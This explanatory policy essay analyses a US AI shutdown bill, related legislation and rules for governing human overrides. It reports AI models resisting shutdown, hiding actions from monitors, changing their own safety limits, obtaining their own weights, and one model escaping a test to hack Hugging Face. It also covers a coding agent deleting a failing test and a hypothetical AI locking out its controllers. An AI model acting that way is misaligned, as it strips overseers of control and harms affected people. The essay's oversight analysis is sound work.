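On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used export control law, which restricts who may receive sensitive technology. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so in practice the order shut the models down worldwide, according to *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), which summarizes an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. The models returned on July 1, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026).

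American customers lost the models too, although the order was about foreigners. A vendor that wants to avoid a repeat now has a reason to ask every user for proof of nationality. That would make the next order less disruptive, but it would also create a register of users that officials could demand.

Rozenshtein complains that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it or by what standard. The order may still have been right. The models were very good at hacking, and if they would have helped criminals break into hospitals, withdrawing them for 19 days may have been justified. But without a legal standard, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the danger was great enough, and it is hard for a company to predict what would get its models back.

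### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue shutdown orders through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026.

The bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it runs such a system, offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

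Read literally, the revenue test excludes the newest models. A model launched in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so its developer would not be covered for it until 2028, by which time a newer model may well have replaced it. The Secretary could fix this, because the bill requires the department to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days and then every year. The same power would let a Secretary redraw the definitions to target or exempt a particular company.

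Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing outputs;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider milder measures as well, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

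An order requires a "covered incident", and the bill recognises four kinds. The first is sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down. The second is conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. The third is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Events during structured testing do not count. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

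Before issuing an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident has occurred. The measures must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company must then preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, and the department must verify its compliance. The Secretary must also report to Congress on the determination, the measures and the company concerned, but the bill sets no deadline.

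A company that objects would have these options:

| Time limit | Step | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours after the order | The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | Stays in force |
| Five days after that request | The Secretary decides, and silence counts as a refusal | Stays in force unless the Secretary agrees |
| 60 days after the order | The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington to review it | Stays in force unless the court intervenes |

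The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no deadline for the court to rule. A Secretary who wanted to keep a model offline could ignore the company's request and wait for the court's ruling.

### Openings for misuse

An official looking for a reason to act against a company could probably find an incident. Hiding an action from a monitor and pursuing an unintended goal both count as incidents, even if no one is harmed. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. The bill mentions critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings only as examples.

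Proportionality is then the main limit. A deleted test would hardly justify a worldwide shutdown, and a court would probably agree. But the Secretary judges first, and the company has to obey in the meantime. The bill also requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, not to the harm that stopping the system would do. The Secretary must consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but has no express duty to do so again when issuing an order, even though the Secretary could then find out which hospitals depend on the model.

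The power to suspend users is more worrying because it can be aimed at individuals. The bill requires a company to be able to suspend anyone whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or the system's terms of service. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, but apart from the general requirement of proportionality, the bill does not clearly require the suspended user to have been involved in the incident.

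Suppose a model hides an action from its monitors, and the Secretary orders the vendor to suspend a dozen accounts, one of which belongs to a group that campaigns against the department. The group might learn of the order, since the vendor must notify affected users where practicable. But only the vendor can ask the Secretary to reconsider or use the bill's route to the appeals court, and a vendor with millions of customers has little reason to challenge an order on behalf of one. The Secretary might not even need a formal order, because a vendor that wants to stay on good terms with its regulator may suspend the accounts on an informal list.

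The Secretary must consult two officials, but this is a weak check because they cannot veto the order and all three serve at the president's pleasure. The public would also struggle to verify that an incident was real, because the bill exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws. Some secrecy is sensible, since a company's submission might describe a security flaw that other attackers could use, but it leaves the report to Congress as the main way for people outside the department to learn what happened.

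The bill has even less on misuse inside the company. It contains no rule on who may use the shutdown function, how many people must agree, how the company should secure it, or whether it must record each use. An intruder or a resentful employee with access to the function could stop the model for every customer. The bill also provides no way for a company to check that an order is genuine, which matters if a convincing forgery arrives at night and delay could cost millions of dollars. CISA might address these points in voluntary standards, but those are due 180 days after the bill becomes law, while the binding rules are due after 90. Companies would therefore have to build the function before seeing the government's advice on how to use it.

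### The incidents behind the bill

Lieu's office says in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) that the bill addresses the problems caused by two recent incidents: the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, and a July breach in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill as introduced would probably not have covered either incident.

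The bill excludes incidents in structured testing, and OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the model escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, the main kind of testing the exclusion is meant to cover, as taking place in a controlled environment. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), citing Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), notes that OpenAI had not yet released the model, which is another obstacle because the bill applies to systems that a company offers to others.

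The mismatch may exist because the bill was drafted before the breach was public. The copy on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably had a different kind of accident in mind. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after the disclosure.

A good reason to exclude testing is that developers provoke bad behaviour on purpose to learn about it, and they would do less of this if every success could bring a shutdown order. If the exclusion ended once a test affected anyone outside it, most of that benefit would remain, and shutdown orders could still apply in a case like Hugging Face, at least for released models.

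Anthropic's models also fall outside the bill because the Secretary can issue an order only after a covered incident, and a dangerous capability is not a covered incident. The sponsors say the government acted because the models were so good at hacking. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, says it lets the government act when a deployed system poses a "credible risk of catastrophic harm". The power in the text is narrower, because credible risk matters only to the rules on what companies must be able to do. The government would have to use export law again for another very capable model that had not yet been involved in a covered incident.

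### Getting a company to obey

A company that defies an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earns $500 million a year from a system, the minimum for the bill to apply, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it could hardly afford to defy even an unlawful order. But a company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a system takes in more than $20 million a day, so it would lose more revenue by shutting the system down than it would pay in fines. The penalty is therefore weakest against the largest vendors, though they would have other reasons to comply, including their reputation and the Attorney General's power to sue them.

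The bill does not let officials shut the system down themselves, and they might be unable to even if it did. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and legally stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. Officials might not know where the system was running, and data centres have backup power, which kept some of them operating when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. If a company refused to act, officials' realistic option would be to go to court. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

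An official who orders a shutdown depends on the company to carry it out, and has to persuade the company to act or explain the order to a judge. This requirement helps guard against abuse, such as an order motivated by a personal grudge, but in a real emergency the system keeps running during the delay. Faster enforcement would make both justified and abusive shutdowns easier.

A company may be willing to shut down its AI but unable to do so. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against the bill, describes a hypothetical AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its controllers. Ordering the company to shut it down would then achieve little unless someone could still reach the servers. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, is less worried about incidents like those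 seen so far. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, he told Hall that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", since it can mean unplugging a cable, but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible.

### When the vendor controls the switch

Vendors can also stop a system for their own reasons, a possibility the Pentagon faced in 2026. According to an editorial in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it wanted unrestricted use of Anthropic's Claude models, including for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that kill without human input. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Around the end of February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the partnership and designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security. The editorial strongly criticizes Hegseth, so it is more reliable on the events than on the reasons for them.

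The dispute raised the question of whether a vendor could disable a model that the military had already deployed, which depends mostly on where the model runs. If soldiers use it through the vendor's own servers, the vendor can close their account. If the military runs a copy on its own isolated network, the vendor cannot reach that copy unless someone has built in a remote control. Even without one, the vendor could still withhold updates or train the next version to refuse certain tasks.

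Whether such a halt would be abusive depends on its purpose. If the contract lets the vendor suspend service when a customer breaks agreed limits on surveillance, suspending it for that reason is a proper use of the right. Threatening to suspend service to get a higher price would be an abuse, even if the vendor gave surveillance as the reason. A general in the middle of an operation might not care about the difference, and would want the vendor to be unable to suspend service for any reason.

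H.R. 9917 could make that impossible. It requires a covered company to be able to stop its system and has no exception for copies that the military or other public bodies use. Read literally, it might require vendors to keep remote control of models in military networks. The government has also taken both sides of this question. In the spring it treated Anthropic as a security risk after the company insisted on limits, but in June it relied on Anthropic's continuing control over its models to cut off foreigners' access.

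John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, that would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it. That would remove the danger of an official using the law to punish a company, but it would rely on companies to stop their own products. Vermeer doubts that they have the right incentives to do so, because a shutdown costs them money and helps their competitors.

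A simple example shows how far those incentives could lead vendors astray. Suppose a week's halt would cost a vendor $50 million and its customers another $150 million, and would prevent a disaster costing $10 billion if one was about to happen. Counting everyone's losses, the halt is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above

$200 million / $10 billion = 2 percent.

If the vendor would bear only a tenth of the disaster's cost, the halt pays for the vendor only above

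$50 million / $1 billion = 5 percent.

When the chance of a disaster is between 2 and 5 percent, a vendor that considered only its own finances would leave the model running when it should stop it. Officials may err in the other direction and order a halt when the chance is well below 2 percent, because they pay none of the $200 million and would take much of the blame for a disaster. The vendor's error is the risk under Kennedy's bill, and the official's is the main risk under Lieu's, although a vendor under Lieu's bill could still stop its model without an order. Both errors could be smaller than this suggests, because real vendors also care about their reputation and about people's lives, and an official may hesitate to shut down a popular product.

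### Where the proposals stand

H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, which will give him more influence over their agenda from January.

Kennedy's bill has made little progress. On September 16 he asked the Senate to advance it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, but Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Paul's question is a fair one to ask about a broad mandate, because a prescription checker has little in common with an AI that might escape human control. The cost and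 revenue thresholds in H.R. 9917 largely avoid this problem.

Kennedy told Fox News that Senate Republicans had "no appetite" to do anything (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’*, 2026). His bill was one of three AI bills before the Senate that month, along with Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Josh Hawley's safety bill, and senators expected none of them to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. By the end of September, wider talks on a bipartisan safety bill had also stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

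States may act before Congress does. In California, recommendations under Executive Order N-9-26 were due on November 16. But another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. By that description, a state could still require a shutdown function but might not be able to make companies report the incidents that would justify using it. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, published an outline that would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal rules do. Broadband Breakfast had not seen a revised text by the end of the month.

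The UK government rejected a House of Lords proposal for an AI kill switch. The headline of Hale's article on the decision, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026), quotes a warning that Britain would remain exposed to superintelligent systems built in the United States. A British order could make a company stop serving British customers, or switch off a data centre in Britain, but it could not shut down an American system running in America. That is a good argument against relying on a national switch to prevent a global disaster, but a weaker one against a switch for ordinary failures, such as a faulty model used in British hospitals, where cutting off British users would be enough.

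### Who decides, and when

The sponsors' main argument is that no one is currently required to be able to stop the most powerful models. Their press release includes an endorsement from Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who compares a shutdown function to the brakes that let a car go fast, because customers will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it. It also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. As described, the poll did not measure how many voters want the Secretary of Homeland Security to decide when to use that ability.

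*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 partly resolves this by letting only the Secretary issue government orders, and only after a covered incident. The bill names no decision-maker or condition for halts that a company starts itself.

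It is also unclear what the order would switch off. The bill covers companies that run a system incorporating a covered model, so a single incident could involve both the model's developer and a software firm that built a product on it. If the fault lay in the product, stopping the product would be enough, while stopping the model would also cut off every other product that used it. The proportionality requirement favours stopping only the product. But Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at Berkeley, pointed out to Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. An official who doesn't yet know where the fault lies may well stop the model.

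The June withdrawal is probably the sponsors' best argument for H.R. 9917, even though the bill would not have covered it. It showed that the government can already force a model's withdrawal worldwide, so the fair comparison is between the bill and that power. H.R. 9917 would at least require an incident, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a specified route to court. But it would leave intact the export powers that Commerce used in June, so an official who found the new rules inconvenient could use those powers instead.

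## Rules for governing the use of overrides

Without a new law, an organisation can decide who may override what, how many people must agree, what they must write down and who checks it later. Hospitals probably have the most experience with such rules, because they have spent years trying to stop staff from bypassing safeguards without good reason, and some have measured the results.

### Narrow and expiring rights

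Limiting an override right to certain people, certain outputs and a fixed period leaves fewer opportunities for abuse and makes it harder for overriding to become a habit. A recruiter might be allowed to change rankings only for the vacancies she handles, and only until she has filled them. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* describes a similar design for patient records, in which a hospital's emergency team sets when emergency access starts and ends, but the design alone does not show that such limits work.

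Grissinger's *Medication Errors Involving Overrides of Healthcare Technology* counted 583 reports of such errors in Pennsylvania in 2013 and 2014. Of these, 77 percent concerned drug-dispensing cabinets, which also featured in the death at Vanderbilt. ISMP's guidance for 2024–25 tells hospitals to allow overrides only for drugs that patients may need urgently, such as antidotes. Staff should have an order for the drug before they take it out, and someone should review the override afterwards.

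*Implementation of Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) Initiatives* tested three measures in a surgical intensive care unit at a US veterans' hospital, using data on 1,783 overrides from January 2019 to February 2020. The monthly override rate fell from 7.63 to 2.90 percent. One-to-one teaching for nurses significantly reduced overrides. An override list and tighter limits on nurses' override privileges had no significant effect overall, although the limits did reduce overrides for fentanyl infusions, which nurses overrode most. The hospital seems to have started with the teaching, which would have left fewer needless overrides for the other measures to prevent, so the lack of a significant overall effect from the limits is only weak evidence against restricting override privileges.

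A small hospital described in the American Hospital Association's *Lean Six Sigma Reduces Risk of Medication Errors* (2016) cut its overrides by 53 percent, to 2.8 a day. But having fewer overrides does not necessarily make them safer. *Analyzing override patterns in profiled automated dispensing cabinets* (Said, Joosub and colleagues, 2024) examines a Saudi hospital where the override rate was 1.9 percent, below the target of 5 percent. Only 3 of its 664 overrides met every requirement, and about a third had no doctor's order.

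Narrowing override rights may leave someone without them in a real emergency, but the rights are often broader than they need to be. *Automated dispensing cabinet overrides* (Paterson, Manning and Schmidt, 2022) found that staff in a paediatric emergency department frequently used overrides when there was no emergency.

A hospital can also keep the right to override broad but make it slightly harder to use. A children's hospital group in Texas now requires nurses to type five letters of a drug's name instead of one, according to American Nurse's *Successful implementation of a five-character override in automatic dispensing cabinets*. The Vanderbilt nurse typed two. Nurses feared delays, but in tests an override took 11 seconds on average, and 65 percent of nurses completed it without help with spelling. The group exempted anaesthesia carts, which hold few drugs and are used by a team that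 has to work fast.

### How many people should have to agree

Under separation of duties, no single person controls every step of an important action. A clerk who overrides a decision should not also review the override or be able to edit its record. The stricter two-person rule requires a second person to agree before an override takes effect. This rule protects against abuse and mistakes, but it can block an override that someone needs.

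Suppose that when a system needs stopping, each overseer independently fails to stop it 1 percent of the time, and that when it does not, each wrongly stops it 1 percent of the time. If either of two people can stop the system, a needed stop fails only when both of them fail:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent.

But a wrongful stop then takes only one mistake:

1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent.

If both people must agree, the two figures swap places. If any two of three people can stop the system, each kind of error requires at least two people to be wrong:

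3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent.

The last column of this table assumes that each person also has a 10 percent chance of being out of reach when the system needs stopping:

| Who can stop the system | Needed stops that fail | Wrongful stops | Needed stops that fail if people may be out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Either of two | 0.01% | 1.99% | 1.2% |
| Both of two | 1.99% | 0.01% | 20.6% |
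| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 3.3% |

The best override rule depends on how rarely a system needs stopping and how harmful a missed stop is compared with a wrongful one. Suppose the system needs stopping on one occasion in 1,000, and everyone can be reached. Over a million occasions, requiring two of three people to act produces about 0.3 missed stops and 300 wrongful ones. Requiring both of two people produces about 20 missed stops and 100 wrongful ones, which is better only if a missed stop is less than ten times as harmful as a wrongful one. Letting either of two people act produces 0.1 missed stops but nearly 20,000 wrongful ones, which is better than two of three only if a missed stop is at least about 100,000 times as harmful as a wrongful one.

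Delay changes this ranking. In the last column, people being absent causes far more failures than bad judgement does, and the fewest stops are missed when either of two people can act. An organisation that wants two people to agree therefore needs more than two on call.

The arithmetic also holds only if people make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if they all look at the same faulty screen. If a tenth of each person's errors come from a cause that misleads everyone at once, the error rate under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.03 percent to about 0.12 percent. If half do, it rises to about 0.51 percent. Adding more people would hardly help, because the shared errors would remain. Giving the second person a different source of information, such as a phone call to the claimant, would help more.

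TechDispatch distinguishes sequential second checks, in which one person reviews another's decision, from parallel ones, in which both decide without knowing the other's view. Parallel checks keep the first judgement from swaying the second but require doing all the work twice. Experiments on visual search give mixed support for second checks. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which having two people search made missing rare targets less likely and another in which it did not.

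Requiring two of three overseers to agree gives less protection against abuse if they can collude. Suppose one overseer in 1,000 would stop the system for a bad reason. If dishonest overseers never recruit anyone, the chance that at least two of the three are dishonest is about 3 in a million. If a dishonest overseer has a 5 percent chance of persuading each colleague to help, the chance of an abusive stop rises to about 300 in a million. That is still much lower than the chance of about 2,000 in a million when either of two people can act alone. Rotating the pairs would make it harder to build the trust needed to collude. A manager and a subordinate make a poor pair, because the subordinate may not feel free to refuse.

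Stopping and restarting usually need different rules. Failing to stop a system when necessary can do permanent damage, while a wrongful stop often wastes only the time until someone restarts it. Restarting is rarely so urgent that people can't consult each other first. For many systems, it therefore makes sense to let one person stop the system but require two to restart it. The person who stopped it should not be able to block the restart, as the Germanwings cockpit door showed. At least one of the two people who approve the restart should have nothing to gain from it.

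Where stopping a system is itself dangerous, as with a hospital triage tool, the rules could let one person switch part of it to a manual backup but require two people to halt it completely. They could also require a colleague to confirm any one-person stop within an hour. If nobody does, it is safer to alert a senior manager than to restart the system automatically, since that could restart a dangerous system only because the colleague could not be reached.

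### Logs and written reasons

Separation of duties achieves little if an overseer can erase the evidence of an abusive override. To expose such tampering, each log entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. A separate office has to keep a copy, or the culprit could hide the change by recalculating the later codes.

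HL7 (2025), a standards body for health data, requires record systems to log every use of break-glass access, including who used it, what for, when, where and why. The AI Act has no such express rule for overrides. Even a log like that can leave out what the overseer knew at the time. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission forum, points out that few organisations could later show which version of a model a doctor had overridden, what confidence score it displayed, or whether the decision was still reversible. These are forum posts, and one contributor promotes their own framework, but the point is sound, because a reviewer who doesn't know what was on the screen can't fairly judge the override.

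Detailed logs have drawbacks. They put sensitive facts about claimants or patients in one more place where a thief could find them, and they let managers watch staff closely. Nobody seems to have measured how much tamper-resistant logging reduces abuse, though investigating abuse would be difficult without it.

Requiring a written reason for each override makes the overseer pause, which may prevent a careless override, and gives a reviewer something to check. On its own, the requirement has not done much to prevent bad overrides. Kentucky's judges had to give reasons and still overrode unevenly by race, and US immigration officers wrote out thousands of objections to low risk scores. Stock phrases weaken the requirement further because they fit any case. A useful rule would require a fact that someone else can verify, such as "the March bank statement shows rent arrears", and would not accept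 "professional judgement" as a reason.

### Checking overrides afterwards

In an emergency there is no time for a second signature, so the check has to come later. For break-glass access to patient records, *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* calls for a mandatory justification as well as the usual log and review. But ISMP reports that hospitals too often skip the review of medication cabinet overrides or do it badly, and that the findings sometimes never reach the managers responsible for nursing.

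Overrides can be too numerous to review individually. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff used emergency access to open about half of 100,000 patient records. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 50,000 records would take one person more than 8,000 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. A hospital in that position first has to fix its ordinary access rules so that emergency access becomes rare.

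Much of the follow-up can be automatic. The best evidence for this is *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022), which studied 444 employees of a large American medical centre whose monitoring system had flagged them for looking at patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them that night, saying that it had identified the access and that such access violated patients' privacy. Only 4 of them (2 percent) did it again within the study period, compared with 90 of the 225 (40 percent) who got no email.

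That is a very large effect for an email, especially since the hospital disciplined nobody until the trial was over. However, nearly all the repeat offences involved the same patient as before, so the email mostly stopped people from going back to a record they had already opened. Culbertson also worked for Protenus, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. And a snooping employee knows that the access was wrong, while someone who overrides an AI system may sincerely believe the override was right, so a quick email would probably do less to change that person's mind.

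Organisations can also look for overseers with unusual override rates. A high rate may point to abuse or habit, and a low one to rubber-stamping. For example, TechDispatch describes an audit which found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a Spanish tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. An auditor can't tell from that figure alone whether the officers used their judgement.

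Chance produces unusual override rates too. A clerk who handles 200 cases a month and overrides 5 percent of them will average ten overrides, but in about one month in 30 the number will fall below 4 or rise above 16 by chance alone. In an office of 100 such clerks, about three would come under false suspicion every month. An unusual rate should therefore lead a reviewer to read some of the clerk's cases, but should not count against the clerk by itself. Managers should not turn the rate into a target either, since staff could meet it by approving bad outputs or reversing good ones.

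As the comparison of the two hospital wards showed, reviewers have to sample approvals as well as overrides. According to TechDispatch, sampling usually finds harm after it has happened and does not help people whose cases fall outside the sample. TechDispatch recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain.

### Planted test cases and drills

Planted errors reveal how many errors overseers miss, which override rates do not show. In airport security, software projects images of fictional weapons onto the X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. As *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains, screeners would otherwise get little feedback, because real threats are very rare. An employer can use the same images to measure each screener's performance.

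*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for AI developers. Developers would plant flawed proposals among those that AI agents submit for the most consequential decisions, such as deploying a model, and report the share that people override. American regulators already require comparable tests in other fields, such as clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose results only the testers know. Outside researchers have planted failures to test the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors.

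Planted cases may also make people better at the job. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. When they added displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary displays, with almost no extra false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common rather than from the feedback. Other remedies have done worse. For example, forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the problem of missed rare targets.

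The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Students who often saw planted Ts became better at finding Ts, but not much better at finding Os. A benefits office that plants only arithmetic mistakes would therefore train its clerks to find arithmetic mistakes, while discrimination went unnoticed. The researchers also used one planted display for every five ordinary ones, a rate few offices could sustain.

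An employer should also include correct outputs that look odd among the test cases. If every test case contains an error, staff can score well by overriding more often, and the office's test results will improve while it makes more mistaken overrides on real cases. Whoever runs the tests must make sure that a fictional claim never leads to a real payment.

Drills test whether people can carry out a halt once they have decided on one. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes an OpenAI incident in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after the review began. Some of that delay may have been justified, but a timed rehearsal would show how much was due to lost passwords or uncertainty about who could decide. TechDispatch also cites research in which exposing people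 to system failures during training reduced automation bias. However, a realistic drill interrupts real work and can cause an outage if it goes wrong.

### Protection for good faith and penalties for abuse

To reduce the fear of blame that leads overseers to approve bad outputs, an organisation can promise not to discipline anyone for an override made in good faith and recorded truthfully, even if it turns out to be wrong. Hospital safety guidance has moved in this direction. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety*, the 2026–27 edition of ISMP's best practices adds a recommendation on safety culture, which includes "good catch" programmes and more reporting of near misses. The recommendation is expert advice and includes no estimate of how many more errors staff would catch.

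Protection for overseers should cover mistakes but not lies. An overseer who misreads a medical report needs training, and may have to stop overriding until the training works. Inventing a medical report is an abuse, even if the resulting decision was correct. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a clerk who has stopped reading the files. A fair rule would give the clerk a warning first, then treat continued failure to read the files as misconduct.

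Penalties are meant to deter abusive overrides, but their severity may matter less than the chance of getting caught. The email trial fits this, since the emails worked without containing any threats. More surveillance does not always help. *Deterrence approach on the compliance with electronic medical records privacy policy* surveyed staff at a medical centre in Taiwan. The more closely they thought the hospital monitored their computers, the less the certainty of punishment affected their intention to follow privacy rules. The survey covered one hospital and measured intentions rather than behaviour, but the paper's advice to monitor in the least intrusive way seems sensible.

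Penalties also have to reach managers who give clerks improper instructions, or the same managers can do it again next year.

### Whether records and reasons deter needed overrides

The strongest reason to keep all these rules light is that they may discourage overrides that people need. Every log entry is potential evidence against the person who made it. If only overrides require a reason, approving a bad output is quicker and safer for the overseer than overriding it, which makes automation bias worse. Fear of scrutiny can suppress overrides, as it did in Poland's job centres.

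Whether requiring a written reason for each override helps depends on which overrides it prevents. Suppose the requirement cuts the loan officer's reversals from 60 to 50 percent of wrong decisions and from 4 to 2 percent of correct ones. She fixes 50 fewer errors but adds 190 fewer, so the bank's total errors fall from 580 to 440 in 10,000 decisions. If she instead gives up on doubtful cases but keeps her bad habits, so that the figures become 40 and 3.5 percent, total errors rise to about 630.

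No one seems to have measured which of these is closer to the truth. The cases of the immigration officers and Kentucky judges suggest that people with strong views will override no matter how much they have to write. Hesitant overseers are more likely to give up on an override, and they may be the more careful ones. An office could find out by planting test cases, requiring written reasons from half its staff, and comparing the two groups.

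In the meantime, it can treat overriding and approving more equally by also requiring staff to justify a random sample of approvals, so that approving is no longer a way to avoid paperwork. The reason should take a minute or two to write. In an emergency, such as when someone's life is at risk, the overseer should be able to act first and write the reason later.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

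The rules so far try to improve how overseers work, but people may be unable to do the job at all. Green surveyed oversight policies, found that people cannot do what those policies call for, and proposes that institutions justify human oversight before they use it. A government agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

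Green's proposal addresses false assurance, since an agency could no longer say that a person will catch the errors without having tested whether people do. The experiments with knee scans and mammograms show that such tests are feasible. Overseers in those experiments caught between a fifth and two-thirds of wrong outputs, a range too wide for an agency to guess how its own staff would perform. The proposal would also cause delays and require expertise. A small town that wants software to sort housing applications may have no one who can run an experiment, and a council vote on a technical report could itself become a formality. People may also check more carefully when they know they are being watched, so the agency would have to keep testing after the launch.

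TechDispatch supports public evaluation before deployment. It also summarises a set of rules by Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers may be incompetent or biased. Laux would require organisations to publish their test results, give oversight bodies narrow powers and limited terms, have several people decide together, and let those affected go to court. Limited terms make it harder for overseers to grow too close to the organisation they check, but they also remove experienced people. This could be a loss if, as among the bail judges, a minority is consistently better than the rest. TechDispatch warns that such rules may fail where the organisation's own norms are biased.

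### Liability pledges

Bauer proposes that firms show their oversight works by promising to pay a fixed sum if their work turns out to be faulty. Customers can see that a firm has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer can catch the AI's mistakes. A firm without capable overseers would expect to pay often and would avoid making the promise, so customers could tell which firms have capable overseers.

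The sum has to be large enough to matter. If a job is worth *v* and the customer can prove a failure with probability *θ*, the pledge *L* makes the customer whole on average only if

*L* ≥ *v*/*θ*.

For a job worth €60,000 and a 60 percent chance of proof (*θ*), the pledge is €100,000, or 1.67 times the loss. If the firm checks its work with the same AI model that produced it, the check may miss the model's errors, so *θ* falls and the pledge has to grow. The firm must also be able to pay the pledge, and courts must be willing to enforce it. English courts refuse to enforce a payment that is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest.

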